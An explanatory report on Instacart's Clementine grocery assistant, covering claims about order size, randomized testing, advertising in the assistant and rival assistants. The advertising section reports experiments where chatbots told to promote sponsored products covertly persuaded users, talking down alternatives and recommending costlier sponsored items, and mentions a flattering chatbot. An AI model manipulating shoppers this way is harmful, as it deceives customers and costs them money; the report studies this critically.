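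Order history is harder to match. New accounts are fairly easy to compare, but they have no past orders, so they can't be used to test "order my usuals". A tester would have to place the same orders on every service for several weeks, or persuade the companies to provide accounts with identical histories. Ordinary customers should also use the assistants for their own shopping, so that the tester can record what they edit and the total time they take to finish a cart.

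The number of carts needed for a test depends on how small a difference the tester wants to detect. If one assistant produced good carts 70% of the time and another 85%, about 120 carts from each would usually be enough to show the difference. Distinguishing 80% from 85% would take about 900 from each. Draft carts cost nothing, so the tester could check most of them on screen and order only a sample to measure how often shoppers find the items.

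## What the published order figures show

Instacart said three times in 2026 that the orders customers place with Clementine are, on average, larger than usual. This is the only result it has published about those orders, and it hasn't published test scores for Clementine's carts.

| Date | Claim about assistant orders | Average for comparison | Dates in the footnotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Larger than the typical order | $113 | Assistant orders up to 12 June, average for January to March |
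| 6 August | Larger than the average order | $115 | None |
| 9 September | More items than the typical order, and a higher value | $115 | 30 June |

The June version comes from Adams's blog post, the August version from Instacart's *Form 8-K* (2026), which reports its second-quarter results, and the September version from Instacart's launch announcement. None of them includes the size of the difference, so the average assistant order could be worth $116 or $160.

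The June comparison uses different periods, setting orders from as late as 12 June against an average that ends in March. The average for all orders rose by about $2 in the following quarter. If assistant orders had averaged $114, they would have been above the first-quarter average but below the second-quarter one. Later versions of the claim use the higher average, which mostly fixes this problem.

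The September footnote gives only the date 30 June, ten weeks before the launch. That date may apply just to the $115 average or to the whole comparison. If it applies to the whole comparison, the order-size figure in Clementine's launch announcement describes the unnamed pilot and includes no orders placed after the launch.

### What goes into the $115

The $115 is an average across the Marketplace and grocers' own sites. It includes taxes, tips, fees and Instacart+ membership payments, which Instacart counts as part of its gross transaction value. Instacart hasn't said whether it calculates the value of assistant orders the same way.

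Restaurant meals lower the average too. In the third quarter of 2025, average order value fell 4% because of more restaurant orders and a new $10 minimum for Instacart+ members, according to *Instacart Delivers Q3 EPS Beat With Robust Order and GTV Growth* (2025). Few people would use a grocery assistant to order a restaurant meal. If 5% of all orders were $35 meals, the other 95% would have to average about $119 for the overall average to be $115. An assistant order of $117 would then be larger than the average order but smaller than the average grocery order. Business customers, who place large orders, raise the average.

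### How the claim could be true if the assistant does nothing

Suppose 100 customers place one order each. Twenty spend $150 and the other 80 spend $106.25. Ten customers from each group use the assistant, which doesn't affect what they buy.

| Customers | Orders | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Used the assistant | 10 at $150, 10 at $106.25 | $128.13 |
| Didn't use it | 10 at $150, 70 at $106.25 | $111.72 |
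| Everyone | 20 at $150, 80 at $106.25 | $115.00 |

In this example, the assistant's orders averaged $13 more than orders overall because half of the big spenders used it, compared with one in eight of the others. Statisticians call this a selection effect. Instacart's claim would still be true if the assistant made every order placed with it 5% smaller. Those orders would average $121.72, and the overall average would fall to $113.72.

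There are good reasons to expect such an effect. Someone who only needs milk can search for it faster than they can start a conversation, while someone planning a party for 20 has more use for help and was going to place a large order anyway. In The Motley Fool's *Maplebear (CART) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), which uses Instacart's legal name, Rogers gives the example of a customer who asks for four weeknight dinners for under $150. An order close to that limit would be larger than average whichever items the assistant chose.

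Adams takes the larger orders as a sign that customers find the assistant useful for their full weekly shop. That may be true, but a weekly shop is larger than a midweek top-up with or without an assistant, so the difference may come from the type of shop rather than from Clementine. Comparing each customer's assistant orders with their other orders wouldn't rule this out, since one person can use Clementine for the weekly shop and the search bar for the top-up.

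The way Instacart counts orders could add to the effect. It hasn't defined an order "placed with" the assistant, which might include any order with at least one item that the assistant added. Suppose each item has a 2% chance of being added through the assistant. An order of 10 items then has an 18% chance of containing at least one such item, and an order of 40 has a 55% chance. The larger orders would be about three times as likely to count as assistant orders, even though the assistant added the same share of items to both on average.

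PYMNTS's *Instacart Reports Agentic AI Assistant Drives Bigger Grocery Orders* (2026) turned the June comparison into a causal claim in its headline. Instacart's chief executive, Rogers, was more careful on the August call. Asked about conversion and how often people order, Rogers expected the assistant to increase conversion, retention, basket size and order frequency "over time". Larger baskets were therefore still a predicted effect of the assistant two months after Instacart first reported that assistant orders were larger.

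### The test that would settle it

Instacart could find out whether the assistant enlarges orders by deciding at random who gets it:

1. Take several hundred thousand customers and show the Clementine icon to a randomly chosen half.
2. Keep the rest of the app the same for both halves.
3. Record what everyone buys over several months, including people who never tap the icon and people who stop ordering.
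4. Compare the averages for the two halves.

Random assignment puts about the same number of big spenders in each half, and the third step preserves that balance. If Instacart looked only at the people who tapped the icon, it would again be comparing keen users with everyone else.

Including customers who don't use the assistant makes its effect harder to detect. If 10% of customers with the icon use the assistant and it adds $10 to their orders, the average order in that half rises by only $1. Order values vary a lot, and if their standard deviation is $80, reliably detecting a $1 difference would take about 100,000 customers in each half, which a company with millions of customers can manage. The company could then divide the $1 by 10% to recover the $10 effect per user, assuming that the icon doesn't affect people who ignore it.

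Instacart already has the skills for this. It ran randomised price tests until December 2025, and it has spent years measuring whether ads cause extra sales, which is much the same question of whether a customer would have bought the item anyway. AdExchanger's *Instacart goes shopping for incrementality* describes one way it does this, by comparing customers who saw a particular ad with customers who didn't.

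The gradual release in June was a good opportunity for a test because some customers had the assistant and others didn't. Instacart hasn't said whether it chose who got it first at random. Most customers now have Clementine, but the company could still encourage a randomly chosen group to try it and see whether their spending changes.

The test should measure spending per month, because a larger order can mean several things. Suppose a household places four $100 Instacart orders a month and spends $200 at other shops. After it starts using the assistant, its average order rises to $132.

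| What changed | Instacart orders | Spent on Instacart | Spent in other shops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4 at $100 | $400 | $200 | $600 |
| The household combines its orders | 3 at $132 | $396 | $200 | $596 |
| It moves spending from other shops | 4 at $132 | $528 | $72 | $600 |
| It buys more | 4 at $132 | $528 | $200 | $728 |

Order size rises by 32% in all three cases. In the first, Instacart takes in slightly less money because the household buys the same goods but pays for one fewer delivery. The other two cases look identical in Instacart's records, although one household spends no more than it used to and the other spends an extra $128 a month.

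### Growth in the third quarter

The third quarter of 2026 was the first to include orders placed after the launch. Orders rose 10% from a year earlier to 91.4 million, and gross transaction value rose 15% to $10,528 million, according to secwatch.observer's *Instacart to be acquired by DoorDash for ~$17B* (2026). That is an average of $115.19 per order, about $5 more than a year earlier.

The assistant was called Clementine for only 22 of the quarter's 92 days, though millions of people could already use the earlier version. Instacart's orders were also growing before the assistant existed. The company told shareholders that orders rose 14% in the third quarter of 2025, faster than in the quarter when Clementine launched.

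The rise in order value is smaller when measured over two years. Restaurant orders and the $10 minimum had pushed the average down to about $110 by the third quarter of 2025. It was about $114 a year earlier, calculated from 2025 growth rates, so most of the 2026 increase is a recovery from that drop. On the August call, Emily Reuter, Instacart's chief financial officer, attributed the second quarter's higher average to customers doing more of their shopping on Instacart, to club retailers, where people buy in bulk, and to business customers. Reuter didn't mention the assistant as a cause.

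If customers used Clementine for 5% of all orders, it would have to add about $105 to each of those orders to account for the whole $5 increase. At 20% of orders, it would have to add about $26. Instacart hasn't published the share of orders made with Clementine, but an increase of $105 per order is hardly believable, and a 20% share would require very fast adoption.

On 6 August, when Instacart was already planning to launch the assistant across North America within weeks, its best estimate for the third quarter was $10,425 million. The actual figure was 1% higher. The forecast may have allowed for some effect from the assistant, and many other things could account for the extra 1%. The results are compatible with a small benefit from Clementine, no benefit or a small loss.

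### How many people use it

Instacart said in June that "millions" of customers had access to the assistant, which doesn't show how many used it. When an analyst asked about adoption on the August call, Rogers replied with a list of things people do with the assistant and the order-size comparison. In the launch announcement, Instacart said customers start with simple tasks such as restocking and then move on to recipes and meal planning, but it gave no percentages. The customers who kept using the assistant could show that progression even if most people tried restocking once and left.

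Instacart cancelled its 5 November earnings call because of the DoorDash deal and suspended its financial forecasts, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Instacart ad revenue gains 23% to $331m in quarter before DoorDash deal*. The call would have given analysts another chance to ask. Rogers doesn't mention Clementine in the statement on the results that Rijo quotes. No figures for Clementine's users, their retention or their monthly spending appear to have been published since the launch.

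The most useful figures would be the share of customers who have ordered with Clementine and the share of those who ordered with it again a month or two later. Future order sizes will be harder to interpret because Instacart is now testing ads in the assistant, as PYMNTS reported on 4 December, and ads could also make orders larger.

In Instacart's Harris Poll survey, 8% of the 2,059 people surveyed, or about 165, were using AI for meals or groceries. This is the closest thing to a usage figure, but it includes people who ask ChatGPT for recipes, and the survey ran from 2 to 4 June, two weeks before Instacart announced its assistant's wider release. The figure is a baseline for the whole market and doesn't show how many people use Clementine.

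Deciding on dinner is stressful for 83% of respondents, and nearly a third said it is harder than cooking. Instacart reported in June that "more than two in three" were interested in an AI assistant, but in September it reported "more than three in five", with a footnote describing the same survey. Both can be true, since 68% is more than either, but a company seldom switches to a less flattering figure in a launch announcement, so Instacart may have corrected the number or used a different question. Sampling error can't explain the change if both figures come from the same answers. Neither announcement gives the exact percentage or the wording of the question, so readers can't tell whether "interested" includes people who were only slightly interested.

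Adams wrote that far more people are interested in AI than use it because the right product hadn't existed yet. Another possible reason is that expressing interest on a survey is easy, while changing how you shop takes effort. Miller, Instacart's head of advertising, was more cautious about demand, writing in *Building for Value* that nobody knows which new shopping habits will catch on at scale.

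### Is a larger order good for the customer?

A larger order can benefit the customer. If Clementine reminds a customer to buy onions for a curry, the reminder adds a dollar to the order and saves a trip to the shop. Combining four orders into three saves a delivery fee, perhaps $4, though Instacart+ members often don't pay one. The service fee and tip may not fall if they are percentages of the order. The larger saving is probably time, since the customer has one fewer order to plan and put away.

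A larger grocery order can also reduce a household's total food spending. If Clementine suggests a $30 dinner to a family that would otherwise have ordered a $60 takeaway, the family saves $30, but Instacart's figures show only a larger order.

The household in the table that spends an extra $128 a month may also be happy if it eats better. But if the extra food is salad and herbs that nobody uses, the money is wasted. Recipes make such waste more likely because they call for small amounts of ingredients that stores sell in larger packs. Customers may also accept whatever the assistant recommends, as Engadget suggested.

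Instacart's order records could separate some of these cases. A household that buys extra rice and tinned tomatoes, then none for two months, has bought early rather than spent more. One that keeps reordering a product Clementine introduced probably likes it. The records don't show what people throw away or how many takeaways they skip, so Instacart would have to ask customers about these in both groups of a randomised test.

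## Advertising inside the conversation

Brands also benefit from unplanned purchases, and they pay Instacart for the chance to suggest them. Miller runs an advertising business with more than 9,000 brand partners. Instacart kept their ads out of Clementine until December 2026.

### From a bid to the top of the page

Instacart's first ad format was the sponsored product. When a customer searches for "pasta sauce", the results include jars that brands have paid to promote. Instacart's *Securing your place on the digital shelf* (2024) advises brands to aim for the top rows because customers usually buy from those.

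Brands compete for some ad places through auctions, which Instacart distinguishes from the seasonal campaigns it builds with brands. Search auctions usually rank ads by the money each is likely to earn, not by the bid alone. Suppose one sauce brand bids $1.20 per click and 5% of the customers who see its ad would click, while a second bids 80 cents and 10% would click. The first ad would earn an average of 6 cents per view and the second 8 cents, so the lower bidder wins. In a common version of this auction, the winner pays just enough per click to match its rival's 6 cents per view, which here is 60 cents. Instacart's own formula may differ.

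A brand can set one budget, and Instacart's software divides it between sponsored products and display ads, according to Mass Market Retailers' *Instacart unveils AI automation tools to optimize retail media ads*.

Some ads reach people who are looking for something else. Instacart (2024) introduced sponsored recipes, with Mondelez, J.M. Smucker and Hormel as the first brands to try them. Instacart's *Kettle & Fire Elevates Discovery and Incremental Reach with Recipe Ads*, about a broth maker's campaign, gives the example of a customer browsing for spinach who sees a recipe for vegetarian lasagne with sponsored ingredients that weren't on the customer's list.

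According to company data that PYMNTS reported in August, 78% of recipe ad views happen outside the product's usual aisle, and 43% of the ads' sales go to customers who are new to the brand. For ads built around occasions, the figures are 90% and 36%. Both kinds of ads seem to introduce people to new brands, but the other 57% of recipe ad sales go to people who already knew the brand, some of whom would have bought the product anyway.

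### What the ads bring in

Instacart's advertising and other revenue reached $331 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 23% from a year earlier, while orders rose 10%. Rijo calculates that this was 30.2% of total revenue and $3.62 per order, up from $3.23 a year earlier. The increase accounted for about 40% of the company's revenue growth.

The quarterly figure combines advertising with "other" revenue, and ads in Instacart's own app with the ad technology it supplies to grocers. Instacart said that "substantially all" of the category's $1.065 billion in 2025 revenue related to advertising, according to Sacra, a research firm. Sacra puts the margin on this business at 80% in 2021, so advertising probably makes up a larger share of profit than of revenue.

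An assistant without ads could reduce Instacart's advertising revenue. A customer who asks Clementine for a dinner with ten ingredients may skip ten searches, each with sponsored products. If customers placed 10% of orders this way and Instacart earned no advertising revenue from those orders, it would lose about $33 million a quarter. The loss would be smaller if those customers still saw ads elsewhere in the app.

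### Fewer places, worth more

McKinsey's *Rewiring Advertising* describes a shopper who asks an AI assistant for running shoes, gets three options, and so never sees the retailer's sponsored listings. A grocery cart proposed by an assistant leaves even less room for ads because it usually has one product per line. Ten searches with three sponsored products each can show 30 ads, while a ten-line cart has only ten places, some of which will go to the household's usual brands.

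Each place in the cart is worth far more to a brand than a view in search results. Suppose 2% of customers who see a sponsored jar in search results buy it, while 70% keep a jar that the assistant has put in the cart. If the brand makes $1.50 on each jar, a view is worth at most 3 cents and a place in the cart at most $1.05.

The brand should subtract the sales it would have made without the ad. If 20% of customers would have picked that jar themselves, the place in the cart is worth 75 cents. A discount lowers that value further, as AdExchanger notes, because the brand may give it to customers who would have paid full price.

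### Twelve weeks without ads

Miller wrote in a post that Instacart was leaving ads out of its assistant "by design" while the company learned how customers used it. The post also proposed three ad formats for later, which Adweek covered on 18 June in *Instacart Teases the 3 Ad Formats Coming to Its AI Shopping Assistant* (2026).

| Format | Miller's example | Possible conflict with the customer |
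|---|---|---|
| Sponsored recipes and occasions | A bread brand's recipe for someone who asks for quick gluten-free recipes | The recipe may suit the brand better than the meal |
| Offers and deals | Coupons, free gifts and "stock up and save" discounts for someone looking for savings | The discounted product may still cost more than another |
| Product exploration | A row of gut-friendly sodas for someone curious about functional drinks | Similar drinks may be missing because their makers didn't pay |

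Offers can mislead a customer who only wants a lower bill, even though they look like the most helpful of these. In the barbecue example, a $2 coupon would cut the branded soda from $8.49 to $6.49 a case, but the store-brand soda costs $4.99 without a coupon.

At the September launch, Miller told Modern Retail that Instacart was "purposefully going slowly" and wanted to first learn what customers liked. The company still planned to have ads in Clementine by the end of the year, and later in Cart Assistant. Rivals already had such ads, including the sponsored prompts that Amazon Ads sold in Amazon's shopping assistant.

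On 3 December, Instacart announced that it was testing ads in Clementine for the first time, PYMNTS reported. That was 12 weeks after the launch. Miller had scheduled the tests for the second half of the year.

The effect of such ads on customers depends mainly on whether the ads can change the cart. A labelled row of sodas below Clementine's answer doesn't change the proposed cart, and the customer can scroll past it. A sponsored soda already in the cart stays there unless the customer notices and removes it. Sponsored recipes fall in between, because the customer chooses the recipe but may then add all its ingredients with one tap.

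### A sponsored garlic bread

In Miller's example, a customer asks for gluten-free recipes for three people that take less than 30 minutes, and the assistant offers a garlic bread recipe from a gluten-free bread brand. The recipe could meet all of these conditions, though few people would consider garlic bread a full dinner.

Suppose the customer also has $20 to spend, and the assistant's best unsponsored suggestion is a chicken and rice dish for $14.50. The customer has butter and garlic at home, so they only need a loaf to make garlic bread on the side. The store's own gluten-free loaf costs $5.49 and brings the total to $19.99. The sponsored loaf costs $7.99 and brings it to $22.49.

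An ad for gluten-free bread helps a customer who has just given up gluten and didn't know that the store sold any. It becomes persuasion if Clementine praises the sponsored loaf as perfect for the family and barely describes the unsponsored one. If Clementine puts the sponsored loaf in the cart at $7.99, the ad conflicts with the customer's budget.

A company could build this influence into product choice by adding a bonus to the fit scores of sponsored products. If both loaves score 8 out of 10, a bonus of 0.1 would only break the tie. A bonus of 2 would let the sponsored loaf rank above one with a fit score one point higher. Code that enforces the $20 limit would still keep the expensive loaf out of this cart, but a customer who asked for something "budget-friendly" without giving a figure would not have that protection.

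The other method is to instruct the language model to promote certain products. Without such instructions, models may disfavor sponsored products, since those that Allouah and colleagues tested chose products slightly less often when they carried a "Sponsored" label.

### An experiment with a biased assistant

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured what happens when a model does get such instructions. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to an assistant built on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly designated one in five books as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

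| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

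The accuracy column gives the percentage of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. The great majority of participants noticed no bias and scored zero. With the openly persuasive assistant, only 22.3% noticed any bias, but they were usually right about which books it favoured.

Placing the sponsored books first in the assistant's replies made little difference compared with the search page. This makes Miller's row of sodas less concerning, if Clementine describes all the drinks in the same way. The large effect came from the model's arguments. It wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and it tended to add warnings to its descriptions of unsponsored ones. The more it talked down the alternatives, the more likely a conversation was to end with a sponsored choice. A customer would have trouble spotting this in a single reply,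 because a lukewarm description of the store's own bread might be accurate.

Participants could trade their book for $1, and 30% to 39% of each group kept it. The differences between groups weren't statistically significant, so people the assistant had persuaded seemed to value their choices about as much as the others did. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups and about one in the search group.

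The effect could be smaller for groceries. Participants weren't spending their own money, so price gave them little reason to resist, and most had no usual book the way households have a usual coffee. The effect could also be larger, because real advertisers would promote products that suit the customer, while the products in this experiment were chosen at random. The experiment didn't test a cart that the assistant had already filled, where the customer has to act to avoid the sponsored product.

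### Noticing ads and trusting the answer

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 179 people used a chatbot with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. The ads were product mentions worked into ordinary answers, based on what the chatbot had inferred about each person from their messages. Even with a disclosure, 49% of participants noticed no ads. Many noticed the product mentions but didn't think of them as advertising.

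People rated the answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the answers with no ads. When the ads were labelled, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. This gives companies a bad incentive to leave ads unlabelled, because labels can reduce customers' trust in a way that hidden ads don't, at least until customers find out.

It is less clear whether labels protect people. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one, so a modest benefit is still possible. The researchers also tested the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants, which makes the comparison less reliable.

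Two studies outside advertising differ on whether warning people about a chatbot reduces its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested 2,610 people with a chatbot that flattered its users. Explicit warnings slightly reduced trust in the chatbot but had limited effect on whether people followed its advice. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which used conversations about public policy, found that people were less persuaded when they had read that the chatbot intended to persuade them. About 79% of those who read this disclosure remembered it afterwards. People may be more guarded in a political argument than when shopping for groceries.

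People's memory of a label is also a poor test of whether it worked. In the policy study, 29.5% of people who saw no label reported seeing one that identified the chatbot as AI. If most Clementine customers said in a survey that they had noticed the "Sponsored" labels, that would therefore be weak evidence that the labels worked.

Customers may be able to protect themselves by changing how they ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on an experiment in which most of 23 models, after mild encouragement from their operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. The newer study added short instructions from the user. The most effective one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. As the title suggests, a Clementine customer could ask for a table of every gluten-free loaf with its price. This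 might counter a biased description, but it can't reveal a loaf that the software never passed to the model.

### The argument over relevant ads

Miller argues that a good ad adds something to the shopping trip. Customers tell the assistant what they are trying to do, so a brand can respond to that need instead of guessing from a search for "bread". Discounts save money, and discovering a new product can be part of the fun. Without ads, Instacart would have to recover about $3.62 an order from customers, retailers or shoppers, or accept a lower profit.

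In four experiments, *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) found that people who used AI services for free preferred a full-featured version with ads. But Instacart's customers already pay delivery and service fees, so they may be less willing to accept ads. In a survey of only 48 people, *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) found that trust and objectivity were the most common concerns about ads in chatbots' answers.

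Critics worry more about advertisers influencing the answer than about the presence of ads. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that the major chatbots have so far kept labelled ads visibly separate from their answers. Researchers have already designed systems that put advertising into the answer itself, including auctions in which advertisers bid to influence individual words. Labels work poorly in these systems because there is no separate ad to label.

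Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial goals, having outsiders audit the instructions that companies give their models, and limiting the persuasive techniques that shopping agents can use. Clementine could follow the first suggestion fairly easily. One part of the software would build the cart without information about who had paid, and another would display labelled ads beside it. Customers could still discover the gluten-free loaf. Instacart would give up the places inside the cart, the most valuable ones it could sell, so this design would test how far the company puts customers first.

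### What the disclosure rules require

In the United States, the FTC Act bans deceptive practices. The FTC explained in a 2015 policy statement that an ad can deceive people by hiding that it is an ad, even if every claim in it is true. Disclosures must be clear and prominent, which generally means plain words placed close to the ad. In 2013, FTC staff advised search engines to mark paid results with labels and visual cues, and to disclose them out loud if a voice assistant reads the results.

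Canada's Competition Act bans materially false or misleading claims that promote a product, and courts consider a claim's general impression as well as its literal meaning. Ad Standards administers the advertising industry's own code, which prohibits ads that conceal that they are ads.

These rules predate Clementine but fit the garlic bread example well. If a brand paid for the recipe, Instacart should label it where the customer first sees it, not on a separate page about how ads work. If the payment also determined which loaf went into the cart, the label should stay with the loaf until checkout. Otherwise, a customer who adds every ingredient with one tap might assume that Clementine chose the bread on its merits.

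Personalised coupons could also fall under the New York law on using personal data to set prices. If Clementine based a $2 discount on a customer's past orders, Instacart might need to put a notice beside the discount as well as an ad label.

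## Choosing where to shop by conversation

A customer who doesn't want to see ads in Clementine can make the same request to another assistant, though some of the others have ads too. Kroger, one of the largest supermarket operators in the United States, sells its full range through the Instacart, DoorDash and Uber Eats apps as well as its own (Kroger, 2026). Someone who wants tacos for four from a nearby Kroger can therefore ask Clementine, Ask DoorDash, Uber Eats Cart Assistant or Kroger's assistant, or have ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini build a cart on Instacart. The groceries may come from the same shelves in each case, but each assistant has a different record of the household, and different companies get paid.

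Clementine can use the customer's past Instacart orders and saved preferences, and it covers nearly 100,000 stores. Instacart earns money from the customer, the retailer and advertisers.

Kroger's assistant covers only Kroger's own chains, but Kroger may have a fuller record of what the household eats. Modern Retail's *Kroger’s AI shopping assistant has ads at launch* (2026) reports that Kroger's chief executive, Greg Foran, said 95% of its transactions are tied to a loyalty card. That record would include milk the customer bought in person, which Instacart has no record of. Foran was talking about measuring ads, and Kroger hasn't said how much of this record its assistant uses. The customer pays Kroger, but Instacart may still earn something. Chain Store Age's *Kroger introduces in-store agentic AI shopping with Instacart* reported that Rogers described Instacart as the primary delivery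 provider across Kroger's websites and apps.

DoorDash and Uber have records of customers' restaurant orders as well as their groceries. If a household orders pizza every Friday, an assistant with access to those orders could plan four weeknight dinners instead of five. As with Instacart, the customer pays the delivery company, and the store and the platform share the proceeds.

A general chatbot starts with what the customer has told it, such as that they have a new baby or are running a marathon in March. It needs a connection to a store or delivery service for everything else. If that service is Instacart, the customer pays Instacart. Instacart hasn't said whether it pays the chatbot companies for the orders they send.

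Prices can differ too. Kroger says it charges the same in its app as in its stores, so ordering through the app would avoid the markups some retailers add on delivery marketplaces.

### Cart Assistant from the grocer's side

Instacart sells Cart Assistant to grocers that can't easily build what Kroger has, such as a regional chain with a few dozen stores. The grocer can choose the assistant's name, tone and colours, connect a loyalty programme and add recipes. Instacart says the assistant gives those recipes priority when a customer asks for a meal idea. The assistant can appear on search and product pages and use the grocer's live stock and loyalty data. It works through Storefront Pro, Instacart's software for running a grocer's website, so a grocer that already uses Storefront Pro has little to install.

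Food Bazaar, Heritage Grocers Group and Woodman's were live in September 2026. Instacart said Aldi's US stores, Harmon's, Stew Leonard's and the chains owned by The Save Mart Companies would follow.

Neither of the first two grocers Instacart announced, Sprouts and Kroger, is on that list. In November 2025, Sprouts planned to introduce Cart Assistant on its website, app and smart carts within a few months, and Kroger planned to offer it in its iPhone app, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Instacart Debuts AI Grocery Suite, Powers Customer-Facing Agentic Tech for Kroger* (2025). Kroger instead launched an assistant it had developed with Cooklist, another AI company, across most of its chains. It announced the launch on 28 July 2026, although Modern Retail later dated it to August. Kroger hasn't explained the change. Advertising is one possible reason, because Kroger's assistant had sponsored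 products from launch, and Instacart plans to bring ads to Cart Assistant only after it adds them to Clementine.

Heritage, whose chains serve many Hispanic customers, worked with Instacart to add Spanish to the assistant. Adam Salgado, Heritage's chief experience officer, said it would have taken significant time and resources if Heritage had built such an assistant by itself. Matching Spanish requests to products is harder than translating the buttons. The catalogue may list "frijoles negros" only as black beans, and a "torta" is a sandwich in Mexico but a cake in Argentina. Instacart hasn't published how well the assistant handles requests in Spanish compared with English.

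Grocers also worry about giving customer data to a company that works with their competitors. Instacart says it never shares chat history, order history or saved preferences from one retailer's site with other retailers' sites or with the Marketplace. This protects grocers but can inconvenience customers. Someone who has ordered from Food Bazaar through Instacart for two years and then switches to Food Bazaar's own site may find that the assistant there has no record of their usual items.

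Even with the records kept separate, Instacart could train a shared model on them. The model could learn that people who buy taco shells often want salsa without revealing any one customer's orders. Instacart advertises that Cart Assistant benefits from its experience with 1.6 billion orders, but it hasn't said whether it uses data from one grocer's site to train models that competing grocers use.

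### The rival assistants

Most of Clementine's direct rivals appeared within eight months of one another. Uber launched first, in February, with a test version for iPhones. It covered dozens of retailers, including Albertsons, Aldi, Kroger and Wegmans, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Uber Eats Launches Beta Version of AI-Powered Shopping Helper* (2026). The assistant prioritizes products the customer has bought before, according to Uber's *The shortcut your grocery list’s been waiting for* (2026). Uber planned to add meal plans and follow-up questions later.

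DoorDash's assistant had a wider range from the start. DoorDash's *Stop Scrolling, Just Ask* (2026) gives the example of a customer who photographs a biscuit recipe in a grandmother's cookbook and gets the ingredients from their usual grocer. The assistant can also recommend a restaurant, and DoorDash planned to add table bookings within weeks.

Shipt, a delivery service that Target bought in 2017, launched its AI shopping assistant, Ask Shipt, on the same day Instacart launched Clementine, Grocery Dive reported. Ask Shipt can identify ingredients from a photo of a finished dish. The Shelby Report's *AI shopping assistants debuted by Instacart, Shipt* (2026) quotes sample requests for Ask Shipt, including a tailgate party for 25 people and a weeknight meal for five under $35.

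| Assistant | Launch | Where it shops | Documented features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's shopping assistant | 2024 | Amazon | Recommendations, shopping lists |
| Walmart's Sparky | 2025 | Walmart | Photographed lists, past purchases, use inside ChatGPT |
| Uber Eats Cart Assistant | 11 February 2026 | Dozens of retailers at launch | Typed lists, photos, past orders, promotions |
| Ask DoorDash | 11 June 2026 | Stores and restaurants on DoorDash | Recipe links, photos, usual items, check for staples at home |
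| Kroger's assistant | 28 July 2026 | Most Kroger chains, but not Harris Teeter | Recipe links, photos, meal plans, budgets, diets |
| Clementine | 9 September 2026 | Nearly 100,000 stores | Photographed lists, recipes, usual items, deals, saved diets |
| Ask Shipt | 9 September 2026 | Retailers on Shipt | Photos of dishes, occasions, budgets, promotions |

The information about these features comes mostly from the companies' own announcements, so a gap may only mean that a company didn't mention a feature. The rows also go out of date quickly. For example, Uber's assistant couldn't handle recipe requests at launch, but Uber's engineers have since described it doing so.

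The seven assistants' feature lists are now too similar to be a good basis for choosing. Nobody has published a test that gives all seven the same requests, so there is no sound way to rank them. For a household with years of orders on one service, the most practical choice is probably the assistant that has access to those orders.

### Instacart inside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Instacart also lets customers start an order in other companies' chatbots. It launched an app in ChatGPT on 8 December 2025. A connection to Claude followed on 23 April 2026, the date of Anthropic's *Nuovi connettori su Claude per tutti i giorni* (2026). Instacart says it connected to Gemini on 19 May. It later added AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search.

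They work in much the same way. A Gemini user might type "Build me a weeknight dinner plan on Instacart for my family of three." Gemini asks the user to link their Instacart account and choose a retailer, and Instacart's software matches the ingredients to products. The user can swap items or change quantities by asking. Kundu explains in *Instacart Brings Agentic Grocery Shopping to Gemini* that when the cart is ready, one tap opens Instacart, where the user places the order. The cart syncs with the user's Instacart account, so someone can start a cart in Claude on a laptop and finish it in the Instacart app on a phone.

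Instacart doesn't present these connections as replacements for its own app. Kundu's *Instacart integrates with AI Mode in Google Search* describes the app as the place for a full weekly shop and AI Mode as a way to get groceries without switching to another service.

Instacart's rivals use the same chatbots. DoorDash launched a ChatGPT app in December 2025, Walmart launched one in March 2026, and Shipt added ChatGPT and Claude in August. When Instacart's ChatGPT app was new, OpenAI (2025) said ChatGPT would suggest it to users who mentioned food or recipes. Now a user who asks for a chilli recipe without naming a service could be shown any of these apps, and the one ChatGPT suggests first has an advantage in getting the order.

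### The short life of Instant Checkout

At first, ChatGPT users could also pay for their groceries without leaving the conversation. They used Instant Checkout, which OpenAI had introduced in September 2025, starting with sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy. Instacart was the first company to build it into a ChatGPT app. Customers could review the cart and pay by credit card, and the payments company Stripe handled the transaction (Instacart, 2025). An Instacart shopper then picked the order as usual.

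Customers could pay inside Instacart's ChatGPT app for less than four months. OpenAI removed Instant Checkout for Shopify merchants and other retailers on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. On 12 March, Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) named Instacart as the only company whose ChatGPT app still took payment directly. By 27 March, Instacart's app was sending customers to its own website to pay, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026). Instant Checkout may not have gone completely, because TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* noted that OpenAI's documentation still offered it to approved partners.

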